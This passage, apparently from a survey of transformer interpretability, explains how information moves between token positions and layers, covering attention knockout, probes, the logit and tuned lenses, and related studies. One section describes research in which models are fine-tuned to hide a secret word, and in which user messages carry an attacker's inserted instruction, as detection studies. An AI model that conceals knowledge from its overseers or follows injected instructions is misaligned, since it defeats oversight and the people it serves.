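The one-layer figures are means and the last two rows are medians. The 81.2% and 10.7% figures are compatible because the first compounds across layers. A vector that keeps 81.2% of its content in each of 12 layers ends up with about 8% of the original, ignoring any content that leaves and later returns. At rollout's 51.4% per layer, only 0.03% would be left. The 8% and 10.7% are probably close partly by luck, since the attribution figure drops to 30.6% after a single layer, and vector lengths and gradients are different quantities.

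A vector can be almost nine tenths context by one measure, yet its own token can still be recovered from it. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's last-layer vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the token in the same sentence whose embedding was nearest to the map's output. They recovered the right token 93% of the time.

All the figures in the table come from a model that has no causal mask and normalizes the stream after each addition. Most current decoders normalize before each component, so their percentages could be quite different.

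Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, applied a related idea to decoders. Their method starts from the final vector at the last position and works backward. At each step it lists the vectors that were added together to make the current one, scores each by how close it is to the sum, and follows only those above a threshold. For a sum y and one of its parts z, the score before scaling is

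max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

where the length of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries. Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The two parts score 3 and 1, so their importance is 75% and 25%. The method needs only one run of the model. On one standard task it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on activation patching.

The formula does not account for erasure. If one component writes (3, 0) and another removes part of it by writing (−1, 0), the sum is (2, 0) and the second component scores zero, even though the output would be different without it.

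In Llama 2-7B, previous-token heads and heads that merge the fragments of a word were among the most important heads in their layers. Ferrando and Voita also found that, in most layers, attention and the MLPs added almost nothing at the first period of a text, and that the position functioned much like a start token for later tokens. They report the importance of individual components rather than an average split between a token's own content and its context. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching, notes that the method needs no contrasting prompts but tends to produce larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

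### Blocking chosen links

Researchers can also block attention between two positions and check whether the model's answer gets worse. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stop position t from attending to position s by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. The causal mask blocks later positions in the same way.

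The experiments used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership and the answer is "Apple". They tested two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion, on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly. Information blocked in one layer might already have crossed in an earlier one, so the experiments blocked attention across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

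Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. With further experiments, Geva and colleagues developed a three-stage account.

First, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When GPT-2's output layer was applied to this vector, the

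share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

Second, the last position takes in the relation from the other words. Third, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer. For MLPs the figure was 31.3%.

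In the third stage, the attention heads change information as well as copy it. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector favored, so the heads turn a feature that is hard to read at the subject into one that is easy to read at the last position. They also supply some of the knowledge themselves, since in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer.

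### Later tests of the three stages

Later studies have largely confirmed the final transfer from the subject to the last position. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked the same links in GPT-2 and in two Mamba models, which use state-space layers, and the answer's probability dropped notably in late-intermediate layers in all of them. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found similar patterns for English and non-English prompts, although the subject and the relation both mattered in layers 10 to 20, which fits less well with a strict order between them. For questions with several right answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also found that attention carries subject information to the last token in the middle layers. Late MLPs at that token may then help promote the answer.

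*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that information also moves between positions in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. Restoring the original vectors at the subject recovered the answer through most of the network. Around layers 25 to 28, this effect moved to the masked position where the answer belongs.

The role of early MLPs seems to vary more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token.

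The most detailed challenge concerns timing. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ran 2,000 prompts, including the Merkel one, on each of two models. They copied the vectors at the name from one layer into all higher layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. When they replaced the vectors above that layer with those of a different name, the model answered incorrectly more than 99% of the time. So the model prepares the fact early and keeps reading it in later layers, much as the three-stage account predicts.

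But the name's vectors influence other positions before enrichment is finished. Hochman and colleagues reduced the processing at the name to a minimal set of layers that still produced the answer, then tested what each layer did. In 50.1% of cases in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer had to send information to later positions as well as transform the name's own vector. In about 15% of cases, including those where they forced the model onto an alternative set of layers, later positions needed correct information from the first layer. The fact itself is unlikely to be available that early, so later positions may receive the identity of the name and do some of the processing themselves.

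### One route or several

Early spreading matters because knockout cuts only the links the researcher chooses. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", no tokens separate the name from "is". If we block attention from "is" to the name in every layer, no information about Merkel can reach "is". But in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", three tokens separate them ("'s", "mother" and "tongue"). Information from "Merkel" can go directly to "is" or pass through any combination of the three, which makes eight routes before we count the choice of layers.

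*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) argues that a position, through its attention weights, controls only its direct link to an earlier token. It can give that token a low weight and still receive the token's content through the positions in between, because softmax never gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. Most of these indirect contributions may be too weak to matter. But if "tongue" already holds a usable copy of "speaks German", blocking the direct link may change nothing.

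The GPT-2 experiments give weak evidence of such leftovers. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from reading the subject's last token, the share of prompts with an extraction fell from 68.2% to 37.7%. Blocking every subject token reduced it only slightly further, to 30.2%. The remaining cases could come from copies at other positions, information that crossed outside the blocked layers, or answers that the model could guess from the relation alone, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

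A better test for duplication is to block two routes separately and then together. If each carries a full copy of the information, the model stops giving the correct answer only when both are blocked. But eight routes already give 255 combinations to test, and later layers may adjust when a route is blocked.

None of this identifies the feature that moved. A vector carried from "Merkel" to "is" could contain her language, her profession or just the fact that a name came before, and its length would be much the same in each case. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the vectors that attention carried from the subject to the last token in Llama 3 8B. They were large in the middle layers both when the model recalled a fact correctly and when it gave a false answer associated with the subject. Researchers have to look for a feature such as "speaks German" in the vectors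 themselves to find out which positions hold it.

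## What each token position holds about the rest of the text

Researchers can test whether a token's vector identifies the neighboring tokens, which is simpler than looking for a feature as abstract as "speaks German". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) does this with linear probes trained on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes the vector at one position and scores every token in the vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in Llama-2 and 128,000 in Llama-3. The highest-scoring token is the probe's prediction. Some probes predict the token at the vector's own position, and others predict the token one, two or three places back or one place ahead. Each model has 170 probes, one for each of these five offsets at each of the 32 layers, the embeddings and the final output. The training text was 428,000 tokens from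 the Pile, a large mixed collection.

On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy gradually falls with depth for the current and previous tokens and rises for the next token. We would expect this in a model that turns its input into a prediction.

### Token erasure at the end of a name

The last token of a name behaves differently. Feucht and colleagues ran the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. For a subject such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy at recovering "Star", and even "Wars" itself, from the vector at "Wars" falls sharply in the early layers. Other tokens in the same prompts show no such fall. They called this effect token erasure, and the score they later built to detect it compares layer 1 with layer 9 because the fall happens so early.

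Words split into several tokens follow the same pattern. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to the whole word. The first and middle tokens of a name lose much less information than the last one. When the name is a single token, a probe can identify the token before it almost 100% of the time. Erasure therefore seems to depend on the model having several tokens to merge, which fits the three-stage account of factual recall, where the model gathers information about a subject at its last token.

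A token's own identity comes from its embedding, so it needs no attention. The previous token's identity can arrive only through attention, but a probe may be able to predict it from the current token alone. "Angeles", for example, usually follows "Los". The probes on the embeddings measure how accurate such predictions are, because no attention has happened at that point. Any accuracy above that level in later layers reflects a copy carried by attention. At the end of a name, this copy becomes unreadable to the probes within a few layers.

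Feucht and colleagues checked whether the probes for Llama-2-7b had seen too few names in training. They found that names and the other test sequences were about equally rare in the training text, with a median of zero occurrences for both. A shortage of names should also have hurt the probes on first and middle tokens.

Erasure is clear on average but doesn't reliably identify individual words. An algorithm that picks out stretches of text with strong erasure was tested on 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the stretches it picked were names or multi-token words, but it found less than 2% of all the names and multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the stretches it picked were names or multi-token words. Some of the other stretches were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", that a model could plausibly treat as units.

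### Why a failed probe does not prove deletion

"Erasure" describes what happens to the probe's accuracy. The model may still have the information in another form.

The vector at "Wars" might change from separate codes for "Star" and "Wars" to a single code for the film series. Anyone who knows the name could still recover both tokens from that code, and so could a linear probe that had learned that this direction implies "Star". But most of the test names never appeared in the probe's training text, so it could not learn their codes. The probe may therefore fail even though the information remains, and the control that rules out an imbalance between names and other text does not rule this out. A probe trained on many examples of the same names would be a fairer test of deletion.

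Evidence also suggests that models can recover the tokens themselves. When concept heads in Llama-2-7b copy a word such as "waxwing", they attend to its last token, so the vector there must contain enough information to spell at least part of the word. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same vector, so it would be very surprising if the information about the tokens were completely deleted.

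The safest reading is that a copy in one simple, general code disappears while the information survives in a code specific to the name. This is still a serious problem for anyone trying to find every mention of "Star", because a probe that works well on most tokens fails at the position where the model gathers information about the name.

### Tokens that come later

A position cannot receive anything from later tokens, but its vector can still contain information about them because the model's task is to predict them. For example, the 28-layer GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to produce "New". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether "York" can also be read from that vector.

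They compared four methods. Two were linear maps trained on 100,000 tokens. One map scored the whole vocabulary directly, and the other predicted the final vector at the next position, which the model's output layer then turned into a token. The other two methods transplanted the vector into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and let the remaining layers process it. One used a fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used a learned prompt of ten input vectors, which the researchers optimized to make the model's continuation match the original as closely as possible.

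With the learned prompt, the model produced the right token two places ahead just over 48% of the time. A baseline that used only the frequencies of adjacent tokens was right 20.1% of the time. The table shows accuracy for several types of token at the position that supplied the vector. These results are from layer 14, where the learned prompt worked best.

| Token at the position | Learned prompt | Fixed prompt | Linear map to final vector | Linear map to vocabulary |
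|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more characters | 52.1% | 18.0% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Lowercase, after a space | 51.9% | 19.2% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| Punctuation | 47.8% | 16.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Number | 33.3% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

The types overlap, and the row for numbers rests on only about 24 of the 1,000 test cases.

The learned prompt recovers more than the linear maps, which again shows how much a linear reader can miss, but the comparison is uneven. The transplant methods predict "York" after the model has been given "New", while the linear maps have only the vector at "in". This extra information can't explain the whole gap, because the fixed prompt had it too and usually did worse than the linear maps. But a learned prompt may make better use of it. The learned prompt also runs the vector through half of GPT-J's layers, so those layers may compute some of the information that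 seems to be read from the vector.

Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which made the test set easier. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Accuracy on names was 44%, no higher than on other text.

The next token is easiest to read from the last layer, while the token after it is easiest to read from the middle layers. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers represent the whole answer, such as "New York City", and the last layers narrow it down to its first token.

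The later token "York" doesn't exist yet when the model processes "in", so the "York" in that position's vector comes from information about Madison Square Garden. Attention brought this information to "in", and the model derived the city from it there or on the way. At the next position, "New", the model can either read "York" from the vector at "in" or go back to "Garden" and derive the city again. The transplant shows that the model can read "York" from the vector even when it can't derive the city again, because the unrelated prompt never mentions Madison Square Garden. In the original text the model could do either, and the experiment doesn't determine which it does.

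### Summaries at commas and full stops

Names and punctuation are two places where information gathers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captured most of how a range of models represent sentiment, with praise at one end and criticism at the other. The direction was active on emotional words, and also on commas and names that have no sentiment of their own. They called this the summarization motif.

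Removing the direction from the model's vectors while it classified sentences from film reviews cut its above-chance accuracy by 76%. Removing the direction only at commas cut it by 36%. On a two-way choice, a model that is normally right 90% of the time would fall to about 60% in the first case and 76% in the second.

The comma result is stronger evidence than any probe could give that the model uses the sentiment stored at the commas. The emotional words were still intact, so if the commas held only spare copies, removing those copies would have had no effect. Later layers must therefore rely considerably on the commas. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about sentiment. If so, removing one direction could leave some sentiment behind, and the 36% may understate what the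 commas contribute.

A comma is the same token in a good review as in a bad one, so any difference in sentiment at its position must have come through attention. Attention could have copied sentiment already computed at earlier words, or it could have copied only the identity of words such as "dreadful", from which an MLP at the comma then computed the sentiment. In the second case, the model computes the same feature twice, once at the word and once at the comma. We can't distinguish these cases by removing the sentiment direction at the comma, because the effect would be the same in both.

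*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested models on prompts stripped of punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". The models did consistently worse on tasks that need specialist knowledge or long context. In one version of the test, GPT-4o was asked to delete only what it judged safe to remove without changing the meaning. The paper interprets the results as evidence that models store important context at such filler tokens. The results fit that view, but deletion could also hurt performance in other ways. It makes the text unlike most of what the model saw in training, and it removes punctuation that helps readers parse a sentence whether or not models store context there.

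A more precise experiment leaves the text unchanged and sets the vectors at chosen positions to zero. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) did this in GPT-2, one layer at a time. At layer 4, the question mark's vector was both necessary and sufficient. The model did badly when only that vector was zero, and well when every other vector was zero. In layers 0 to 4, full stops were necessary but not sufficient.

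These results seem to conflict. If the question mark alone is enough at layer 4, the model should still perform well without the full stops, yet zeroing them there led to poor performance. The researchers hypothesize that the many other tokens still present dilute the question mark's signal. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Performance fell steadily as more tokens were restored. This fits their hypothesis, because attention weights must add up to 1 and every extra token can take some.

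A copy that is sufficient by itself may be useless as a backup in the full text, because later heads split their attention among many positions and so dilute the copy's contribution. The model can therefore fail after losing one of two positions, even if each holds enough information for the answer.

### How plural marking spreads through a clause

Copying is easier to isolate in grammar, because changing a single letter in the input can change the correct word many tokens later. After "The bird that I saw eating the worms in the park this morning", the next verb should be "is", and changing "bird" to "birds" makes it "are". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces this difference through Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model.

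The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of each attention and MLP layer. An SAE is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. The researchers then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. When a feature's strength differed between the two prompts, they set it to its value from the other prompt and measured how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed across 367 verb pairs.

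In pairs like these, any difference at a later position must have come from the noun through attention. Information that the noun was plural reached the last token before the verb by two routes, one direct and one through the token right after the noun. When the noun was itself the last token, the model needed no attention. Even in the long sentences, every feature that affected the choice of verb was on the noun, the token after it or the last token before the verb.

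The interventions had large effects. In one set of sentences, setting a plural-noun feature to its singular value moved a plural-verb feature at the last token 75% of the way to its own singular value. One attention head accounted for 56% of the link between these two features.

Yet copies turned up in many more places than the routes required. With a plural subject, another plural-verb feature appeared on every token of the clause following the subject, such as "that", "I" and "saw". Solinsky and Pakhomov describe this as "spray and pray". A reasonable explanation for the apparent waste is that the model predicts the next token at every position during training, and the text so far doesn't determine where the verb will come. Writing the plural everywhere makes it available wherever a verb comes next.

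The strategy can make predictions worse. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural copied from "lawyers" pushes the model toward a plural verb. Removing that copy from the last token increased the model's preference for a singular verb.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors, which gives some direct evidence about whether attention carried the plural itself or carried the noun, with each position then computing that the noun was plural. In one set of sentences, a single feature in one head's value vector explained more than half of the effect for about 54% of the links they traced. So for many links, most of the effect came from one compact piece of information about number, though the rest could have traveled in other forms.

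Two things complicate counting copies. Pythia-70M has many features for plural nouns but hardly any for singular ones, so it seems to treat singular as the default. A sentence with a singular subject may therefore have no number feature to copy, even though a probe could detect "singular" at every position from the absence of the plural feature. Searches of the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b showed the same imbalance. The SAEs also produced pairs of features that behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that each pair was one feature that the SAE had split. If so, counting them separately would overstate the model's redundancy.

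### A secret word that appears nowhere in the text

The plural started at one token and spread from there, but some information has no such starting point. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned three copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Each copy differed from its original only by an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

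The researchers read the vectors with natural language autoencoders. In each autoencoder, one model describes a vector in a short paragraph and another reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The autoencoders had been trained on the original models, and the researchers used them without modifying them on the fine-tuned copies. They generated a description at every position of the conversation, using vectors from one layer about two thirds of the way up.

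The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model. It already appeared in descriptions of positions in the user's message, before the model began to reply. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was 21% in the user's message and 15% in the reply. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 24% in the user's message and 28% in the reply.

The describing model is very unlikely to have guessed the word from the surrounding text. The questions never contained the word, and only 3 of the 384 full conversations did. The three copies of each model also received identical questions, so a guess based on the text would have been the same for all three. The table gives the share of positions where the description contained the right word, and the share in the identical text where it contained another copy's word.

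| Model | Right word, all positions | Right word, identical text | Another copy's word, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Descriptions pointed to the word more often at some token positions than at others. A simple statistical model that knew only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the reply, ranked a position whose description pointed to the word above one whose description didn't 83% to 90% of the time. The other positions may still contain the word, since a short description has to leave out most of the vector's content.

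The word wasn't in the text, so attention can't have copied it from there. The information comes from the adapter's weights, which are the same at every position, so at least one position must have derived the word from them. Attention could then have carried it to the other positions, or each could have derived it separately. The comparison between fine-tuned copies can't distinguish these possibilities. Blocking attention between positions would help, because any position that still showed the word must have derived it independently. If many did, the same feature would clearly have many separate origins, and removing it from any single position would achieve little.

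In the same study, some user messages contained an instruction inserted by an attacker. Descriptions pointed to that instruction 13 to 66 times as often inside the inserted text as elsewhere in the message. This difference isn't evidence against spreading, because these attacks add the instruction after the ordinary content. Most of the other positions therefore come before the instruction, and the causal mask prevents them from holding any information about it.

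### Do positions store work for later tokens?

Later positions can read everything a layer writes at an earlier position. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested how much of it they need, using a 12-layer model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2. The model has 46,080 components, counting each MLP neuron and each dimension of each attention head separately. For each of 206 confident predictions, Oskin found the small set of components that together supplied 90% of the net push toward the predicted token. The median set had 57 components.

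Oskin then removed every other component at that position. If the removed components had been preparing information for later tokens, removing them should affect the current prediction only slightly but make later predictions worse. For comparison, he kept a random set of the same size and removed the rest.

At the current token, keeping the chosen set did about a quarter as much damage as keeping a random one. On later tokens, the damage was almost equal, with a median ratio of 0.98 over the next 16 tokens and between 0.98 and 0.99 up to 512 tokens. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model's work at a position is not mainly for later tokens, and attributes most of it to maintaining the residual stream.

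The ratio only weakly supports this conclusion. Both conditions remove more than 99.8% of the components at the position, and nearly all of the removed components are the same in both. They would therefore do similar damage to later tokens whether or not those tokens depended on the removed components. The ratio does show that the 57 chosen components are no more useful to later tokens than 57 random ones.

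Predictions of later tokens evidently depend little on most of what a typical position computes. Removing almost all processing at one position raised the cross-entropy (the usual measure of prediction error) of the next 16 tokens by 0.09 when the model kept the chosen set and 0.07 when it kept a random one. This is a rise of roughly 3% from the model's normal cross-entropy of about 2.9.

That could mean the position stored little of value, or that the information also existed elsewhere. The removal left the token's embedding in place, so the model could still use it at later positions to recompute some of what was lost. The model could also use copies of the information at other positions. And the medians describe typical positions, whereas the sentiment experiments found heavy reliance on commas. One could test whether models store results for later use at a few special positions by repeating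 the removal only at commas and the last tokens of names, and comparing the damage with that at ordinary words.

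## What the logit lens shows about persistence across layers

Copies also build up within a single column of the grid, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The simplest way to look for them is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. For the vector h(t,l) at position t after layer l, the lens computes

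LogitLens(h(t,l)) = W_U·Norm(h(t,l))

Here Norm is the normalization the model applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each token. The model's real output also includes everything the later layers add to h(t,l), so the lens shows what the model would predict at this position if those layers added nothing.

### When an answer appears and whether it stays

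In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 medium one solved example (France, Paris) and asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer. For the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moved in the ranking. "Poland" then rose to first place and was still there after layer 18. In layer 19, the MLP's output moved "Warsaw" into first place, where it stayed through the last layer.

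The last token of this prompt isn't "Poland", so attention must have copied the country there from the question. The lens showed this copy just before the model used it. "Poland" may still have been in the vector after it lost first place, since the lens shows only that "Warsaw" now scored higher.

"Warsaw" may have stayed on top partly because the residual stream carried it and partly because later MLPs added more of it. Merullo and colleagues took the output of the layer 19 MLP and inserted it into runs on nonsense text that kept repeating another country's name. When that country was China, the vector promoted "Beijing". But they had to substitute it for several MLP outputs, from layer 18 to layer 23, and even then the right capital came first only 21.3% of the time. They think the model probably adds such vectors over several layers.

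Other predictions appear and then fade. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied the lens to a model translating from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. English function words, such as "the", had a combined probability of 1.2% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts containing wrongly answered examples. The accuracy of their intermediate predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so a model can predict the right answer at an intermediate layer and a wrong one at the end.

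### The tuned lens

The logit lens works only if middle layers represent upcoming words in the same directions as the last layer, and in many models they don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

To fix this, Belrose and colleagues trained a translation for each layer, a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

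TunedLens(h(t,l)) = LogitLens(A_l·h(t,l) + b_l)

Training adjusted A_l and b_l, with the model's weights frozen, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output, whether or not it is correct, training does little to push the lens toward answers that the model itself would not give.

The tuned lens had lower prediction error than the logit lens on every model family tested: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM. It was also much less biased. The logit lens favored some tokens so heavily that its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B, averaged over a large amount of text, differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

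Another comparison used prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. The prediction should settle at a lower layer for questions that the model learned early in training. In Pythia 12B, the tuned lens showed this pattern on all 11 tasks, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave higher correlations on three of the tasks but negative correlations on two others.

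However, some of what a trained lens shows can come from the lens itself. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses on four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. They interpret these early predictions as statistical guesses by the model. Later layers replace about 60% to 80% of such guesses. But if a vector contains little information about the next token, training will push the lens itself toward common tokens. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens to address this, but I am still wary of counting an early "the" as something the model has stored.

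In a test that didn't use the logit lens, they took the last position's vector while the model was classifying the sentiment of a text and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D after a swap in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a late layer. The rest of the question was intact in both cases, so after an early swap the remaining attention layers could copy the answer options to the last position again, replacing what the swap had removed.

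They also found that the later tokens of an answer such as "New York City" become readable at much lower layers than the first token. If the answer first becomes readable at layer 25 of one position, "York" at layer 12 of the next can't have been copied from that layer. Either the answer existed earlier in a form that the lens couldn't read, or the model computed "York" separately, perhaps just because it often follows "New".

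### Three phases of a prediction

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions that the lens corrects most strongly and compared them with those of the next layer. The similarity rises over the first layers, stays high for many layers and falls near the end. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction matched the model's final one.

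| Phase | Average share of layers | Trained lens matches | Logit lens matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| Last | 21% | still rising | 30% to 50% |

For most of the model's depth, the final prediction is often present in a form that the logit lens can't decode. The last layers make large additions in a few directions, which rewrite the prediction in the form that the unembedding matrix uses. In these models, the logit lens therefore likely first shows an answer at the layer where this rewriting happens, even though the answer may have been determined much earlier.

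The steady middle phase fits the idea that the residual stream carries a prediction from layer to layer in the same encoding. This evidence is indirect because the directions that a lens corrects most may not be the ones that hold the prediction, and Lombardo and colleagues didn't intervene on the models to check.

### Ten readings of one vector

Suppose layer 10 writes "German" into the vector at "is" and no later layer changes that vector. A good lens can then read "German" at layers 10 to 19, but these are ten readings of the same vector. The lens would give the same readings if each layer erased the word and wrote it again, so we need other evidence to distinguish the two cases.

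Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map can predict a layer's vectors from those of the layer before. Their score is the share of the variation that the best linear map explains. It was close to 1 in every decoder they tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, and reached 0.99. When they subtracted the earlier vector and predicted only what the layer had added, the score dropped significantly. Most of the similarity between layers therefore comes from what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Each layer's addition is small compared with the stream, so vectors from adjacent layers point in nearly the same direction.

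The stream can still look very different at distant layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is 30% as long as the stream and at right angles to everything already in it. (Lombardo and colleagues found that additions were nearly at right angles to the stream.) By Pythagoras, the stream grows by about 4.4% per layer, a factor of √1.09. The cosine between vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, is then 0.96 for neighboring layers, 0.65 for layers ten apart, and 0.21 for layers 36 apart. Yet the original vector is still there in full as one part of the sum.

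A score of 0.99 is also weak evidence about any single feature. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, an average direction accounts for about 0.024% of the variation, so the unexplained 1% could contain about 40 such directions. A layer could therefore compute a few dozen features from scratch without lowering the score much. Checking individual features requires other tools, such as learned dictionaries.

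A layer that rotates everything, putting each feature in a new direction, could also produce a high score. The tuned lens provides some evidence against this. In Pythia 12B, a translation trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only slightly more error, which wouldn't happen if each layer completely changed how features are encoded. The added error was larger when the overall statistics of the two layers' vectors were less similar (the rank correlation between added error and layer similarity was −0.78).

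Oskin measured persistence more directly in the 12-layer model described earlier. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. He also found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the vector it received. A linear map can't create information, so most of what looks new in a layer's output is a copy of old content written in other directions.

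In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the vectors in the residual stream get about 4.5% longer with each layer between layers 5 and 41, growing almost fivefold in total. Since the lens normalizes the stream before reading it, a vector that was added earlier and stays the same has less effect on the lens's output at each layer. Suppose the logit for "German" is 5 higher than its closest rival's at layer 5, which makes it about 150 times as likely. If only the stream's length changed, the lead would shrink to 3.2 ten layers later (25 times as likely) and to 1 by layer 41 (less than 3 times). So when the lens shows a prediction holding steady or getting more confident through these layers, later components must have reinforced it or pushed down its rivals.

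### Leftovers in sorting models

The most direct test is to take an old contribution out of the stream and see whether the model misses it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, did this in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. Each model reads 16 or 32 numbers in random order and then writes them out from smallest to largest. Its final vector at each position is a sum of only five parts:

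e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

These are the token's embedding and the outputs of the first attention layer, the first MLP, the second attention layer and the second MLP. Of the 40 models in this test, 17 needed both attention layers to sort. Gatmiry and colleagues ran two experiments on these 17, with 500 random lists for each model.

In the first, they removed a₁ from the stream right after the first MLP had read it, so the second layer and the output layer ran without it. At least 98.5% of the answers stayed the same in every model, and the average was 99.9%. Yet none of their two-layer models could sort if the first attention layer was missing from the start. So the model needs a₁ only for the first MLP, and after that a₁ stays in the stream as a leftover that a probe might still read.

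The second experiment left m₁ in place for the second layer and subtracted it only from the final sum. In 12 models, at least 91% of the answers stayed the same. In the other five, only 2% to 47% did, so their output layers were still using m₁ directly. Four of these five had a vocabulary of 1,024 numbers, the largest among the 40 models, and the fifth had 512. So the same component can be no longer needed in one model and essential in another with almost the same design, and we can't tell which from its presence in the stream.

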